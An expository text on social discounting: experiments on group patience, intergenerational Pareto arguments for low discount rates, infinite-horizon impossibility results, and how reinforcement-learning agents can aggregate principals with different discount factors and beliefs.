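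In *Patience and Time Consistency in Collective Decisions*, Denant-Boemont, Diecidue and l'Haridon (2013) tested a majority rule with 60 subjects at the University of Rennes, who each attended three sessions four weeks apart. Working alone, each subject named the smaller, earlier sum they considered as good as €100 four or eight weeks later. In fixed groups of five, they did the same for €500 to be shared equally. Group members saw one another's answers in four anonymous straw polls, then voted, and the median answer became the group's decision.

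Denant-Boemont and colleagues counted a decision as patient if the subject or group would not accept any less money to get it sooner. By this standard, 42 percent of individual decisions and 81 percent of group decisions were patient. The median rule alone can't explain the gap. If members had repeated their private answers, and patient answers had been spread at random among the groups, only about 36 percent of group decisions would have been patient.

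Half the subjects usually voted differently from how they had chosen alone, and nearly all the changes were towards patience. When exactly two of the five members gave a patient answer in the first straw poll, one short of a majority, the group still made a patient decision 36 percent of the time. Among subjects classed as patient, 78 percent got their way in most of the group decisions, compared with none of those classed as impatient.

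The subjects in the experiment had little to gain from lying, yet their votes did not match their private choices. This casts doubt on the claim that a median vote reveals people's true rates. The subjects may have learned from the others, followed the crowd, or thought that a different standard applied to shared money. The experiment can't separate these explanations, and a planner would want to respect votes based on learning or a different standard more than votes that followed the crowd.

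The groups also looked more consistent than individuals. Denant-Boemont and colleagues repeated the choices in later sessions, so they could test whether people kept to their earlier decisions, which Jackson and Yariv's experiment with subjects as planners could not do. On average, individuals departed significantly from their earlier answers in one of two tests, while groups did not do so in either. A simulated planner who added up the members' private answers was inconsistent in much the same way as the individuals.

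But the groups were consistent largely because they were patient. A group that always demands the full €500 has no discount rate that could change between sessions. The experiment also had only twelve groups, and people willing to attend three sessions over eight weeks may be unusually good at planning. It shows that deliberation can remove a disagreement about waiting one or two months for money. Petra, Milo and Ines disagree about three decades, so four straw polls are less likely to bring them to agreement.

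## Future generations as principals

Votes and straw polls leave out people who do not yet exist, including those who would live beside the town's leaking waste store in 150 years. A planner could count them as principals too, but they can't tell it what they want, and its choice will affect both what they want and which people come to exist.

### A wider unanimity

Feng and Ke (2018), in *Social Discounting and Intergenerational Pareto*, keep the requirement that a planner respect unanimous agreement, but widen the group that has to agree. Under their intergenerational Pareto principle, the planner must prefer one plan to another when every member of every generation, from the present one onwards, prefers it. In their model, everyone shares a common consumption stream, and each person lives for one period, has one descendant in the next, and cares about later periods for the sake of descendants.

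Feng and Ke's principle requires the planner to follow fewer preferences than the ordinary Pareto principle does, because later generations must also agree. If everyone alive wanted to ruin a lake for their own benefit, the ordinary principle would make the planner go along with them. Feng and Ke's principle lets the planner refuse, because later generations would object.

Feng and Ke also require the planner to discount by the same factor in every period and to give positive weight to every member of every generation. Harsanyi's theorem then implies that the planner maximises a weighted sum of the utilities of all living and future people. They ask which discount factors such a sum can produce.

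### The weights behind a constant rate

The simplest case has one person per generation, and all of them discount by the same factor b. Let u₀ be the utility that the living generation gets from its own period, u₁ the utility the next generation gets from its period, and so on. Each generation's total utility U also includes its concern for descendants:

U₀ = u₀ + b·u₁ + b²·u₂ + …

U₁ = u₁ + b·u₂ + b²·u₃ + …

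Subtracting b·U₁ from U₀ leaves u₀, and in general uₜ = Uₜ − b·Uₜ₊₁. A planner with the factor B values a plan at u₀ + B·u₁ + B²·u₂ + …, and substituting for each u turns this into

U₀ + (B − b)·U₁ + (B − b)B·U₂ + (B − b)B²·U₃ + …

So the living generation has a weight of 1, and the generation t periods later has a weight of (B − b)Bᵗ⁻¹. If b is 0.95 and B is 0.99, the weights are 1, 0.04, 0.0396, 0.0392 and so on. The next table shows how they combine.

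| Whose own period | Counted by the living | Added by generation 1 | Added by generation 2 | Added by generation 3 | Planner's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The living | 1 | – | – | – | 1 |
| Generation 1 | 0.9500 | 0.0400 | – | – | 0.9900 |
| Generation 2 | 0.9025 | 0.0380 | 0.0396 | – | 0.9801 |
| Generation 3 | 0.8574 | 0.0361 | 0.0376 | 0.0392 | 0.9703 |

A planner who gives any positive weight to later generations will be more patient than the people now living. Each generation values its own period and later ones but not the periods before it existed, so including later generations adds weight to the future and none to the present.

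Each later generation has a small weight, but if the generations never end, their combined weight is (B − b)/(1 − B) times that of the living, or four times in the example.

If B were lower than b, the later weights would be negative, and the planner would count a plan's appeal to later generations against it. Suppose B is 0.9 and the living can give up 94 units so that the next generation gains 100. The living value that gain at 95, so they favour the trade, as does the next generation, but the planner values it at 90 and refuses.

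A planner that is more patient than living people may still not be patient enough to protect future generations. The voters in the town discount at 5 percent a year. If the planner treats each year's residents as a new generation, any lower rate satisfies the principle, but the planner would reject the cheap design only at a rate below about 3 percent. At 4 percent it satisfies the principle and still approves the design, so the principle allows the planner to overrule the voters without requiring it to.

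### Shared tastes and different tastes

People within each generation also differ in patience. Feng and Ke show that the minimum patience the planner needs depends on whether people also differ in their tastes. If everyone discounts exponentially, everyone gets the same utility as the others from each outcome, and the future has a last period, the planner's discount factor only has to exceed the least patient person's. If tastes differ enough that nobody's utility is a combination of the others', it has to exceed the most patient person's.

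Suppose the Alden family uses a discount factor of 0.9 per generation, the Brandt family 0.5, and a planner 0.7. A project would take 80 units from each family now and give each 100 units in the next generation. The living Alden values the project at +10 and the living Brandt at −30. Because they disagree, the planner may refuse it.

Now suppose the project restores a forest that only the Aldens care about. The Aldens give up 80 units now and get 100 later, while the Brandts neither gain nor lose. No Alden, living or unborn, objects. The planner still refuses, because it values the later 100 units at only 70. To avoid overruling the Aldens on projects that concern nobody else, the planner has to be at least as patient as they are.

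Feng and Ke conclude that a discount rate near zero is justifiable, because tastes almost always differ and some people are very patient. If people show present bias, only the rate at which they discount distant periods matters. Feng and Ke's *Supplement to "Social Discounting and Intergenerational Pareto"* (2018) shows that in an endless future the planner must eventually become at least as patient as the most patient person, even if the planner's discount rate can change over time.

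The slightest difference in tastes is enough to cause the jump from the least to the most patient person, but the jump matters little when the difference is slight. If the Brandts like the forest almost as much as the Aldens do, hardly any project can help the Aldens without also affecting the Brandts. A planner with a discount factor of 0.7 would then contradict unanimous preferences only when little was at stake.

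The result for shared tastes is also weaker than it sounds, because a positive weight can be tiny. A planner with a factor of 0.7 can give the living Alden a weight of at most (0.7/0.9)ᵗ if the last generation is t periods away. That is about 1 in 1,900 for 30 generations and 1 in 80 billion for 100. If there is no last generation, no positive weight is small enough. This is why Feng and Ke's lower limit rises to the most patient person's factor in an endless future, even when everyone has the same tastes.

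Their results also set no upper limit on patience when the future is finite. With b at 0.95, a planner with a factor of 1.5 gives successive generations weights of 1, 0.55, 0.83 and 1.24. This planner passes the test because all the weights are positive, even though it values later people's utility more than that of the living. The principle can be used to argue against a high discount rate, but stopping at zero needs a separate argument.

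Billot and Qu object that a planner more patient than everyone in a society is hard to justify by its members' preferences. The objection is good if the members are only the people alive now. Feng and Ke would answer that future generations are members too, and that the living cannot speak for them.

### Regret, bequests and inherited poverty

Economists had argued for patient planners before, usually with one person representing each generation. In *The social discount rate*, Caplin and Leahy (2004) start from regret about past spending. A woman of 70 may wish she had spent less at 40, but her older self had no say at the time. They argue that private choices are therefore the most short-sighted of all the Pareto-efficient plans, and that policymakers should be more patient than private citizens.

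Feng and Ke's supplement applies their method to one person's successive selves. The woman with present bias described earlier discounts the first year of delay by 30 percent and each further year by 5 percent. A planner who discounts at 5 percent throughout, ignoring her present bias, gives her present self a weight of 1, next year's self 0.25 and the following year's 0.0625. This supports the common practice of ignoring present bias when judging what is good for a person, at least if her later selves deserve some weight.

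A mother who cares about her son leaves him money until giving him another dollar would be worth no more to her than spending it herself. A planner who counts the son's own utility in addition to hers wants her to leave more. In *Intergenerational Altruism, Dynastic Equilibria and Social Welfare*, Bernheim (1989) found that, under fairly weak conditions, families who make such transfers do not reach a planner's optimum on their own.

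Bernheim also found that concern for descendants usually makes a planner's aims inconsistent over time. Suppose each generation values the next one's utility half as much as its own, and the planner gives equal weight to parents, children and grandchildren. The children's period then gets a total weight of 1.5, with 1 from the children themselves and 0.5 from their parents. The grandchildren's period gets 1.75. When the parents die and the planner stops counting them, these weights fall to 1 and 1.5. The grandchildren's period now has more weight relative to the children's, so the planner wants to save for the grandchildren some of the money it had left to the children.

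Feng and Ke's planner avoids this by letting each generation take over its parents' weight. In the example with 0.95 and 0.99, the children's weight rises from 0.04 to 1 when they become the living generation. Their parents would have agreed with them about everything still to come, so the planner still takes everyone's view of the future into account.

*Inequality and Social Discounting* (Farhi and Werning, 2007) studies families whose needs change at random in ways the planner cannot observe. If the planner gave extra money to everyone who claimed a special need, everyone would claim one. So a family that asks for more now must accept less later, and part of that loss falls on its descendants. When the planner gives weight only to the first generation, an efficient plan makes inequality grow without limit, and everyone's consumption tends to zero.

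This route to poverty differs from Ramsey's because it does not depend on differences in patience. Farhi and Werning show that giving later generations some weight of their own, even one that shrinks towards zero over time, keeps inequality bounded and lets poor families recover. The planner then has a reason to limit how much any child suffers from her ancestors' bad luck.

### Will descendants share their ancestors' preferences?

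Feng and Ke assume in their main model that children inherit their parents' discount factors and tastes. In their supplement, they show that if patience varies between generations while tastes stay the same within each family, the planner's discount factor has to be higher than that of the most patient person in any generation.

The most patient person may not be born for centuries. If the Aldens and Brandts have one descendant with a discount factor of 0.99, a planner with a factor of 0.95 will go against some preference that everyone shares if the time horizon is long enough. The planner cannot know how patient that descendant will be, so its safest choice is a discount rate close to zero. But this lets one unusual person who has not yet been born set the rate for everyone.

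Changes in taste cause a more basic problem. Suppose the people alive today love the forest and their grandchildren would love a racetrack. Only the living care about today's outcomes, so the planner has to value those by their taste, but it has to value later outcomes partly by the grandchildren's taste. No planner with a single unchanging taste can do both. Feng and Ke solve this by letting the planner's taste change over time and assuming that the living value what their descendants get as those descendants will value it, which means a forest lover would have to want her grandchildren to have a racetrack.

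The planner's choice may also shape those tastes. If it keeps the forest, the grandchildren may grow up loving forests, and if it builds the track, they may grow up loving races. Either choice would then please the people who inherit it. Feng and Ke treat tastes as given whatever the planner does, so their principle cannot settle this case. The planner would have to judge which grandchildren would have better lives on some basis other than their preferences about forests and racetracks.

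### Which people will exist

A large decision also affects who is born. If the town builds the safe store, different people will move there for work, meet different partners and have different children. After 150 years, perhaps none of the residents would have existed if the town had built the cheap one. The victims of the leak may therefore owe their existence to the cheap design. If their lives are worth living despite the leak, it is hard to say that the design made any of them worse off.

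Parfit called this the non-identity problem. It affects the intergenerational Pareto principle directly, because asking which design a future resident prefers assumes that she exists under both. If only people who would exist either way can object, none of the leak's victims can.

The planner can avoid this conclusion by treating each future principal as a position that somebody will fill, much as a law can give duties to the next mayor before anyone knows who that will be. It then compares how well off the residents would be under each design, whoever they are. Parfit defended a similar principle, that if the same number of people would live in either of two outcomes, the outcome in which people are worse off is worse, even if they are different people. On this view the leak counts in full. That seems right, since it would be strange if the town could excuse the harm by changing who suffers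 it.

But a position has no wishes, so the planner cannot defer to it as the trustee deferred to the saver. A planner who compares positions is judging which future would be better, and cannot treat agreement between positions as consent.

Positions also cannot be matched one to one when two plans lead to different numbers of people. Suppose one plan leads to 1,000 people with 50 units each and another to 1,200 people with 45 units each. The second has the higher total, 54,000 against 50,000, but the lower average. A unanimity condition cannot rank the two plans, because 200 positions are empty under the first. Feng and Ke keep the size of every generation fixed, so a planner whose choices affect population size needs a further theory.

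### Counting the same concern twice

In the example with 0.95 and 0.99, nearly all the weight on the next generation's utility comes from its parents' concern for it. Some economists, including Peter Hammond, James Mirrlees and Robin Boadway, have argued that a planner should not count this concern.

Suppose two sick children would each gain 100 units of utility from the only available dose of a medicine. One has four living grandparents, who each value her utility a quarter as much as their own, and the other has no living relatives. If the planner counts the grandparents' concern, treating the first child is worth 200 units and treating the second is worth 100. Most people would find it unfair to give the second child less weight for having no relatives.

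Leaving out the grandparents altogether also seems wrong, because they might grieve for years. But a planner can count their grief, which is part of their own lives, without counting their wish that the child should do well, which concerns her life. For descendants who will live long after the grandparents have died, only the wish remains, so the case for leaving it out grows stronger with time.

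If a planner gives every generation's total utility equal weight, double counting can make later periods count far more than the present, because earlier generations also care about them. For example, if each generation discounts by a factor of 0.95 per period, the present counts once, the next generation's period counts 1.95 times, and the one after that counts about 2.85 times. Periods far in the future count nearly 20 times.

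The imbalance arises partly because the planner leaves out the dead. If it also counted very many past generations, their concern for descendants would raise the weight on the present to 20. Every period would then count equally, and concern for descendants would no longer affect the ranking of plans. Eden (2024), in *The Irrelevance of Intergenerational Altruism for Social Discounting*, reaches a related result in a model that adds up the utilities of past, present and future generations in a growing population. If future generations have enough weight, concern for descendants makes almost no difference, and Eden concludes that policymakers can mostly ignore it.

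Feng and Ke's lower limit on patience, however, depends on counting people's concern for what happens after their own death. Everyone in their model lives for one period, so all concern for later periods is of this kind. If the planner ignores it, b is in effect zero, and any positive B satisfies the principle. Someone who thinks that people have no claim over what happens after they die could therefore accept the proof and still use a high discount rate.

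People usually respect the wishes of the dead about their own property, as when they carry out a will. They may also owe something to those who made sacrifices for a shared purpose. But neither reason gives a dead generation authority over how much other people's welfare should count. The equal importance of later people's lives gives the planner a better argument for a low discount rate than their ancestors' wishes do.

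### Does a low rate favour the young?

A planner with a discount rate still has to compare people of different ages who are alive together. A low rate may seem to commit the planner to favouring the young. Suppose savings earn 4 percent a year, so that a dollar grows to $3.24 in 30 years. A planner who discounts old people's consumption at 2 percent a year values $1.81 for an old person then as much as $1 for an old person now. Because $3.24 is more than $1.81, the planner would then seem to do better by giving the dollar to a 35-year-old, who can save it until she is 65, than to someone who is already 65.

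Buhai (2026), in *When Does Social Discounting Favor the Young?*, shows that this conclusion depends on comparing people who are alike in other relevant ways. A planner may value a dollar for someone highly because it gives her interests priority, or because she needs the money more. Buhai separates the two by dividing the dollar's value to the planner by its value to the person. One example has an old person and two young ones, one of whom needs money more:

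| | Value of a dollar to the planner | Value of a dollar to the person | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old person | 6 | 2 | 3 |
| Young person in greater need | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| Young person in less need | 4 | 1 | 4 |

In dollars, the planner favours the needier young person most, then the old person, then the other young person. In ratios, the order is reversed. Knowing people's ages and the planner's discount rate isn't enough to tell which group the planner favours.

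Comparisons of people's weights must also be consistent with one another. If Ann counts twice as much as Ben, and Ben three times as much as Cleo, then Ann must count six times as much as Cleo. If no chain of valid comparisons connects two groups, their relative weight is undetermined without a further assumption.

Buhai tests this in a model economy by comparing people aged 25 to 34 with people aged 45 to 54. Every valid individual comparison favours the younger person. Yet the overall ranking favours the older group under one assumption about how to connect the separate parts of the population. Without any such assumption there is no overall ranking, although the ranking within the largest part that contains both groups favours the younger one. These results come from a calibrated model and do not measure how any government treats its citizens. But they show that choosing a discount rate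 for later generations leaves much about fairness between age groups undecided.

### Equal treatment when generations never end

With a finite number of generations, a planner can treat everyone equally by adding up their utilities with equal weights. The sum also respects the Pareto principle, since it rises whenever one generation gains and none loses. With infinitely many generations, the sum may be infinite for every plan, and this is not the only difficulty.

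Suppose one plan gives successive generations 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, and another gives them 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on. The second should rank higher because it is better for one generation and worse for none. But both plans contain infinitely many ones and infinitely many zeros, so the planner can turn one into the other by changing which generation gets which number. A planner who does not care which generation gets what should therefore rank them equally, which contradicts ranking the second higher.

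A planner might adopt a weaker form of neutrality that ranks a plan the same when finitely many generations exchange places. Dong-Xuan and Bich describe even this as incompatible with the strong Pareto axiom, under which a gain for any single generation improves a plan. Peter Diamond proved a version of this incompatibility in 1965 for planners whose rankings do not change abruptly when utilities change slightly. In 2003 Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra removed that condition and proved that no planner can satisfy both requirements and also give every plan a numerical score.

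Their proof goes roughly as follows. Label each generation with a different fraction between 0 and 1, using all the fractions. For any number r between 0 and 1, let plan P(r) give 1 unit to every generation whose label is below r, and 0 to every other generation. Let P⁺(r) be the same plan with 1 unit for one additional generation.

1. P⁺(r) must score higher than P(r), because one generation gains. This leaves a gap between the two scores.
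2. If s is larger than r, P(s) must score higher than P⁺(r). Infinitely many generations have labels between r and s, so the additional generation can exchange places with one of them if necessary, and P(s) still helps others.
3. The gaps for different values of r therefore never overlap.
4. Every gap contains a fraction, so there would have to be at least as many fractions as values of r. But the fractions can be put in a list, and the numbers between 0 and 1 cannot.

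A ranking without scores can meet both demands, but William Zame showed in 2007 that nobody can describe one explicitly. So in practice a planner has to give something up, such as ranking every pair of plans. Under the overtaking criterion, which Dong-Xuan and Bich trace to Carl Christian von Weizsäcker, one plan beats another if its running total eventually stays ahead. The criterion can't rank two plans if switching from one to the other gives successive generations +1, −2, +2, −2, +2 and so on, because the running total of these changes alternates between 1 and −1 forever.

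A planner could instead give up the strong Pareto axiom. Judging a plan by its average outcome over the whole infinite future treats all generations alike, but the suffering of the first thousand generations does not change that average. Dong-Xuan and Bich's more general criterion also allows Banach–Mazur limits, which give a stream of outcomes the same value when every outcome shifts by one period, and which also ignore any finite number of generations.

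Planning is easier if the planner expects humanity to die out eventually. If the chance of extinction is 0.1 percent every year, the expected number of remaining years is about 1,000, and the planner can give equal weight to every generation that comes to exist. The planner has to consider an infinite future only if the risk falls fast enough to leave some chance that humanity never dies out.

### How early generations can decide everything

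Planners who discount avoid the impossibility by treating generations unequally. Their weights are all positive and have a finite sum, so they can score plans and respond to every generation's gain. But the total weight on generations beyond a given date shrinks towards zero as that date moves further away. If utilities have upper and lower limits, then whenever the planner prefers one plan to another, the utilities of some finite number of early generations are enough to determine the choice.

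Suppose utilities range from 0 to 100 and the planner discounts by a factor of 0.99 per generation. Plan A gives 100 units to each of the first 460 generations and 0 to every later one. Plan B gives 99 units to each of the first 460 generations and 100 to every later one. The planner prefers plan A because, after discounting, one extra unit for each of the first 460 generations outweighs the loss of 100 units for each of the infinitely many later ones.

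Feng and Ke's planner gives every generation positive weight, but it makes the same choice if it uses this factor in an endless future. Their requirement of positive weight is therefore much weaker than a guarantee that distant generations can affect the decision.

The economist Graciela Chichilnisky called this a dictatorship of the present. In 1996 she proposed that a planner should avoid both this and a dictatorship of the future, in which only the infinitely distant future counts, as it does for a planner who looks at the long-run average. Her criterion combines the two kinds of value:

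a × (discounted average) + (1 − a) × (long-run level)

Here a is between 0 and 1, and the long-run level is the limit that the generations' utilities approach, if there is one. When a is 0.9, plan A scores about 89 and plan B about 99. The planner now chooses plan B, because its long-run level is 100 and plan A's is 0.

Chichilnisky's criterion respects the Pareto principle but gives up equal treatment, because exchanging the utilities of the first generation and the hundredth still changes a plan's score. The extra weight on the long-run level protects people from permanent losses, but it belongs to no particular generation and does little for those who suffer a long temporary loss. A disaster that ruined every life from generation 1,000 to generation 2,000 would hardly affect the discounted average, and it would not affect the long-run level if people later recovered.

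There may also be no best plan. Suppose the valley can build a flood barrier that takes 100 units from the generation that builds it and gives each later generation 1 unit. Discounted by 0.99 per generation, the later gains total 99 units, so building lowers the discounted average slightly, but it raises the long-run level by 1. With a at 0.9, building now improves the score by 0.091, building in 100 generations improves it by 0.097, and never building leaves it unchanged. Postponing construction by one more generation always improves the score, so a planner that chooses afresh in every generation never builds the barrier, just as the planner that restarted every year never expanded Alice and Bob's hotel.

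## Artificial agents that serve several principals

The planner that keeps postponing the flood barrier would eventually build it if it remembered and kept to its first plan. Many artificial agents choose without remembering their earlier plans, so they can keep postponing in the same way.

Computer scientists usually describe an agent's task as a Markov decision process. In each state of the world, the agent takes an action, which produces a reward and leads to a new state, sometimes partly by chance. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the agent looks for the policy with the highest discounted total of rewards. In reinforcement learning, it does so by trial and error. If all rewards share one discount factor, the agent loses nothing by using a memoryless policy, which depends only on the current state, but such a policy can do worse than one with memory when rewards have different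 discount factors.

### Play or work

Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, gives an example with two objectives, play and work. They could belong to two principals or to one person with mixed feelings. In each period the agent either plays, which earns 0.5 units for play, or works, which earns 0.3 units for work. The discount factor is 0.5 for play and 0.9 for work. There is only one state, so nothing the agent does changes its later options. It adds up the two discounted totals with equal weights:

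| Plan | Play | Work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play forever | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Work forever | 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Play once, then work | 0.50 | 2.70 | **3.20** |
| Play twice, then work | 0.75 | 2.43 | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play once and then work. But after the first period the agent is in the same state as before. If it recalculates with equal weights, the same plan is best again, so it plays forever and ends up with the worst total in the table.

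A memoryless policy can't carry out the best plan either, because the plan is to play in the first period and work in the second, and the state is the same in both. The best memoryless policy is to work forever.

### Why the discount factors would have to be equal

Pitis proves that the difficulty is general. His principals and his agent rank prospects, which are all the things that may follow from a given state under a given policy. He sets four conditions:

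1. **Expected utility.** The agent ranks uncertain prospects by their expected utility.
2. **Dynamic consistency.** Before taking an action, the agent ranks the ways of continuing after it exactly as it will once it has taken the action.
3. **Pareto indifference.** If every principal is indifferent between two prospects, so is the agent.
4. **Technical conditions.** The method works for any set of individual preferences, and each principal's preferences can make a difference to the result.

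Each principal also satisfies the first two conditions. Pitis shows that no agent can satisfy all four, except when there are too few policies to compare. By Harsanyi's theorem, the agent's utility is a weighted sum of the principals' utilities. The first two conditions imply that the agent values a plan at the immediate reward plus its own discount factor times the value of what follows.

These two requirements conflict. Suppose the agent compares two ways of continuing from the next period. They are equally good for play, but one is better for work by 1 unit, measured in the next period. The agent can calculate what this difference is worth now in two ways:

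- It can discount first and then add. The unit is worth 0.9 to work now, so it adds 0.9 times work's weight to the agent's total.
- It can add first and then discount. In the next period the unit adds work's full weight to the total, and the agent multiplies this by its own discount factor.

The answers agree only if the agent's discount factor is 0.9. But when two ways of continuing are equally good for work and differ only for play, the same reasoning requires a factor of 0.5, so no single factor works in both cases.

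The planner in Jackson and Yariv's theorem could avoid the conflict by copying one person's preferences, but Pitis's fourth condition rules that out. The conflict disappears if all the principals have the same discount factor. Pitis notes that researchers who merged several tasks into one assumed equal discount factors without justifying it. He adds that an "objective" time preference, if there is one, would also remove the conflict, but the agent would then have to overrule its principals' actual preferences.

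### One number per principal

The argument assumes that the agent uses the same weights in both periods. If the weights can depend on what has happened so far, the agent can meet all four conditions. To do so, it has to multiply each principal's weight by that principal's discount factor after every step. Millner and Heal found the same drift in weights for a planner who keeps to its first plan.

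Playing for one period gains 0.5 for play and loses 0.3 for work, so the agent should play whenever play's weight is more than 60 percent of work's. The weights start equal. After one period they are 0.5 and 0.9, so play's weight is 56 percent of work's and the agent starts working. The ratio keeps falling, so the agent never goes back to play.

The combined reward is now non-Markovian, meaning it depends on the past as well as on the current state and action. Playing adds 0.5 to the agent's total in the first period but only 0.25 in the second, although play itself has not changed.

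Pitis shows that an agent only has to store one number per principal, the product of that principal's discount factors so far. If it had to remember its whole history, it would soon run out of memory, since there are more than a million possible sequences of play and work after 20 periods. If the discount factors are constant, the agent can store just a count of the steps and calculate every product from it. It needs the separate numbers when a principal's discount factor depends on the state or the action, which Pitis allows.

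Pitis's conditions do not determine the agent's own discount factor. They fix the ratio of the weights after one period at 5 to 9, but the agent could record the weights as 0.5 and 0.9, or as 0.56 and 1, and each version goes with a different discount factor. The choice makes no difference when the agent compares plans that start from the same history, but it can matter when the agent compares utilities across different histories. Pitis considers the choice an ethical question and warns against accepting an answer only because it seems to work.

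### Renewing the weights gradually

An agent with drifting weights lets the first period determine everything that follows, which is hard to defend when the principals' preferences change. Pitis therefore proposes two compromises between keeping the first plan and starting over.

Under the simpler approach, the agent keeps to its plan for a fixed number of periods and then resets the weights. Resetting loses little value under the first period's preferences, because they give the distant future so little weight. Under those preferences, playing once and then working for 30 periods is worth about 3.09 whatever happens afterwards, which is already more than working forever. But the agent would play again at every reset.

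Pitis prefers a smoother method, which he calls historical discounting. After each step the agent mixes the drifted weight with a fresh one:

new weight = η × (old weight × principal's factor / agent's factor) + (1 − η) × fresh weight

The agent keeps its first plan if η is 1 and starts over every period if η is 0. For values in between, the old weights gradually lose influence.

He tests the method on a version of the example in which preferences change. Over the first ten periods, a wish to play occasionally replaces the wish to play all the time. Occasional play has a discount factor of 0.9 and earns 0.5 units only if the agent has not played in the previous nine periods. The value of work stays the same.

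| η | What the agent does | Value by the first period's standards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 0.30 | Plays for 5 periods, then once every 10 | 2.635 |
| 0.50 | Plays for 3 periods, then once every 10 | 2.932 |
| 0.90 | Plays once, works for 14 periods, then plays once every 10 | 3.105 |
| 0.95 | Plays once, works for 23 periods, then plays once every 10 | 3.163 |
| 0.98 | Plays once, works for 50 periods, then plays once every 10 | 3.198 |
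| 1 | Plays once, then works forever | 3.200 |

With η at 0.95, the value for the first period is about 1 percent below its maximum, and after two dozen periods the agent acts on the newer preferences. This compromise loses little value, but Pitis supports it with only one numerical example and says it needs more study.

The method also raises again the question he left open. Suppose preferences never change and η is 0.65. If the agent's own discount factor is 0.9, it plays for three periods and then works forever. If its factor is 1, it plays forever, because play's weight never falls to 60 percent of work's. When η is 0.95, the agent plays once and then works under either factor. The agent's own factor therefore matters most when the old weights fade quickly.

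### Computing the best plan

Bahmani and colleagues start from a different question. They take it for granted that the agent should maximise the sum of the principals' utilities as seen from the first date, and ask how hard it is to find the best policy. They prove that the agent never needs to remember more than the current state and the number of steps it has taken, and never needs to choose at random. Their method has three stages:

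1. Find the best policy for the most patient principal. Where several actions are equally good for her, let the next most patient principal choose among them, and so on down the list. This is the long-run policy.
2. For every other action, work out how much each principal would gain or lose if the agent took it once and then returned to the long-run policy. Discount these amounts for each later date at each principal's own rate. A patient principal's loss shrinks more slowly than an impatient one's gain, so from some date onwards no departure is worthwhile.
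3. Work backwards from that date to the present, choosing the best action for each state and step.

In the play-or-work example, the long-run policy is to work, because work has the higher discount factor. Playing in the first period gains 0.5 and loses 0.3. In the second period, the discounted gain is 0.25 and the discounted loss is 0.27, so the agent plays once and then works, as before.

Operations researchers had found parts of this structure decades earlier. *Markov Decision Models with Weighted Discounted Criteria* showed that when an agent adds up rewards with different discount factors, there may be no memoryless policy that comes close to the best total, even if the policy can make random choices. According to *Constrained Markov Decision Models with Weighted Discounted Rewards*, when the agent must also meet constraints, such as a guaranteed minimum for each principal, the best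 policy may involve some random choices early on but still becomes memoryless after some step.

Bahmani and colleagues show that if the discount factors are not too close together, the agent can find the best policy in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

Deciding whether any memoryless policy reaches a given total is NP-hard, even though there are fewer memoryless policies to search. A fast method for this problem would also give fast methods for a large class of other problems, and nobody has found a fast method for any of those.

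A memoryless agent has to treat early and late arrivals in a state alike. Suppose two principals have discount factors of 0.54 and 0.4, and an investment takes 1 unit of reward from each of them and then gives each 1 unit in every later period. Investing changes the sum of their discounted rewards by −0.003 if the agent reaches this choice after two steps, and by +0.006 if it reaches it after three. An agent that counts its steps can refuse in the first case and accept in the second, but a memoryless agent has to do the same in both. Bahmani and colleagues link many choices of this kind so that finding the best combination amounts to solving a hard logic puzzle.

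Choosing at random recovers part of the loss. For Alice and Bob's hotel, the best memoryless policy without randomness is never to expand, with a total of 13.5. An agent that expands with a probability of one in four each year has an expected total of 13.67, but the best plan with a step counter reaches 14.11. (Bahmani and colleagues give one in four as the probability of waiting, but their figure of 13.67 fits a one in four probability of expanding.)

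### When discount factors are nearly equal

Bahmani and colleagues tested their method on an ordinary desktop computer, using randomly generated problems with two actions per state. Running time grew linearly with the number of states (up to 2,000) and with the number of principals (up to 101). In larger problems, with up to 100,000 states, the first stage took most of the time.

The computation took longer when the discount factors were closer together. With 30 states and two principals, it took about 0.3 seconds when one factor was 1.32 times the other and about 0.01 seconds when it was 16 times the other. The sister who owns the wood has a factor only 1.06 times her brother's, so the tests do not cover disagreements as mild as theirs.

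In the worst cases the agent has to plan very far ahead. Bahmani and colleagues construct one such case with discount factors of 100/199 and 101/201, both about 0.5025. At some point the agent can either stay where it is or leave. Staying gives the first principal 1 unit in every period and the second nothing. Leaving gives both of them 2 units immediately and the second another 2 in every later period. The first principal slightly prefers to stay, since staying is worth 2.01 to her and leaving is worth 2. Leaving is worth 4.02 to the second.

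The first principal is very slightly more patient, so the agent should eventually do what she wants. But the second has about 400 times as much at stake, and the difference in patience takes 120,324 steps to outweigh that. Until then, the agent should leave whenever it faces this choice.

This example is less alarming than it looks, because an agent that planned 40 steps ahead and then acted arbitrarily would lose almost nothing. Each step roughly halves the value of everything that follows, so after 40 steps the choice is worth less than a hundred-billionth of a unit.

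A more realistic difficulty arises when the principals are patient and the agent's steps are short. For the siblings, the sister's relative weight takes about 37 years to grow tenfold, which is 37 steps for an agent that acts once a year and about 19 million for one that acts every minute. The sister still gives benefits that far away 69 percent of their full weight. The agent could avoid most of the computation by updating its weights once a year, with little loss to either sibling. Close discount factors therefore make an exact solution require a lot of computation, but they seldom prevent a good approximation.

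### Principals who disagree about the facts

Harsanyi's theorem also assumes that everyone uses the same probabilities. *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (Desai, Critch and Russell, 2018) studies an agent whose principals have different beliefs. In its example, a robot has to divide a cake between two owners, also called Alice and Bob. Each owner values half the cake at 20 units and the whole cake at 30. Alice is 90 percent sure the cake will look red to the robot's sensors, while Bob is 90 percent sure it will look green.

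If the robot splits the cake, each owner gets 20 units. If it instead gives the whole cake to Alice when it sees red and to Bob when it sees green, each owner expects 0.9 × 30 = 27 units, because each thinks the color that favors them is 90% likely. Both therefore prefer the second plan, which is in effect a bet between them.

Desai and colleagues prove that an efficient agent has to settle such bets. It multiplies each principal's weight by the probability that principal assigned to what the agent observes. If the robot sees red, Alice's weight becomes nine times Bob's, and she gets the cake.

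This shift in influence resembles the drift caused by impatience, except that nobody knows in advance who will gain. If the principals differ in both patience and beliefs, the agent would multiply each principal's weight by both her discount factor and the probability she assigned to what happened. In the play-or-work example, the weight of the principal who likes work grows by a factor of 1.8 relative to the other's in each period. If the principal who likes play kept assigning twice as much probability to what happened as the other did, her relative weight would grow instead, and the more patient principal would no longer determine the agent's choices in the long run.

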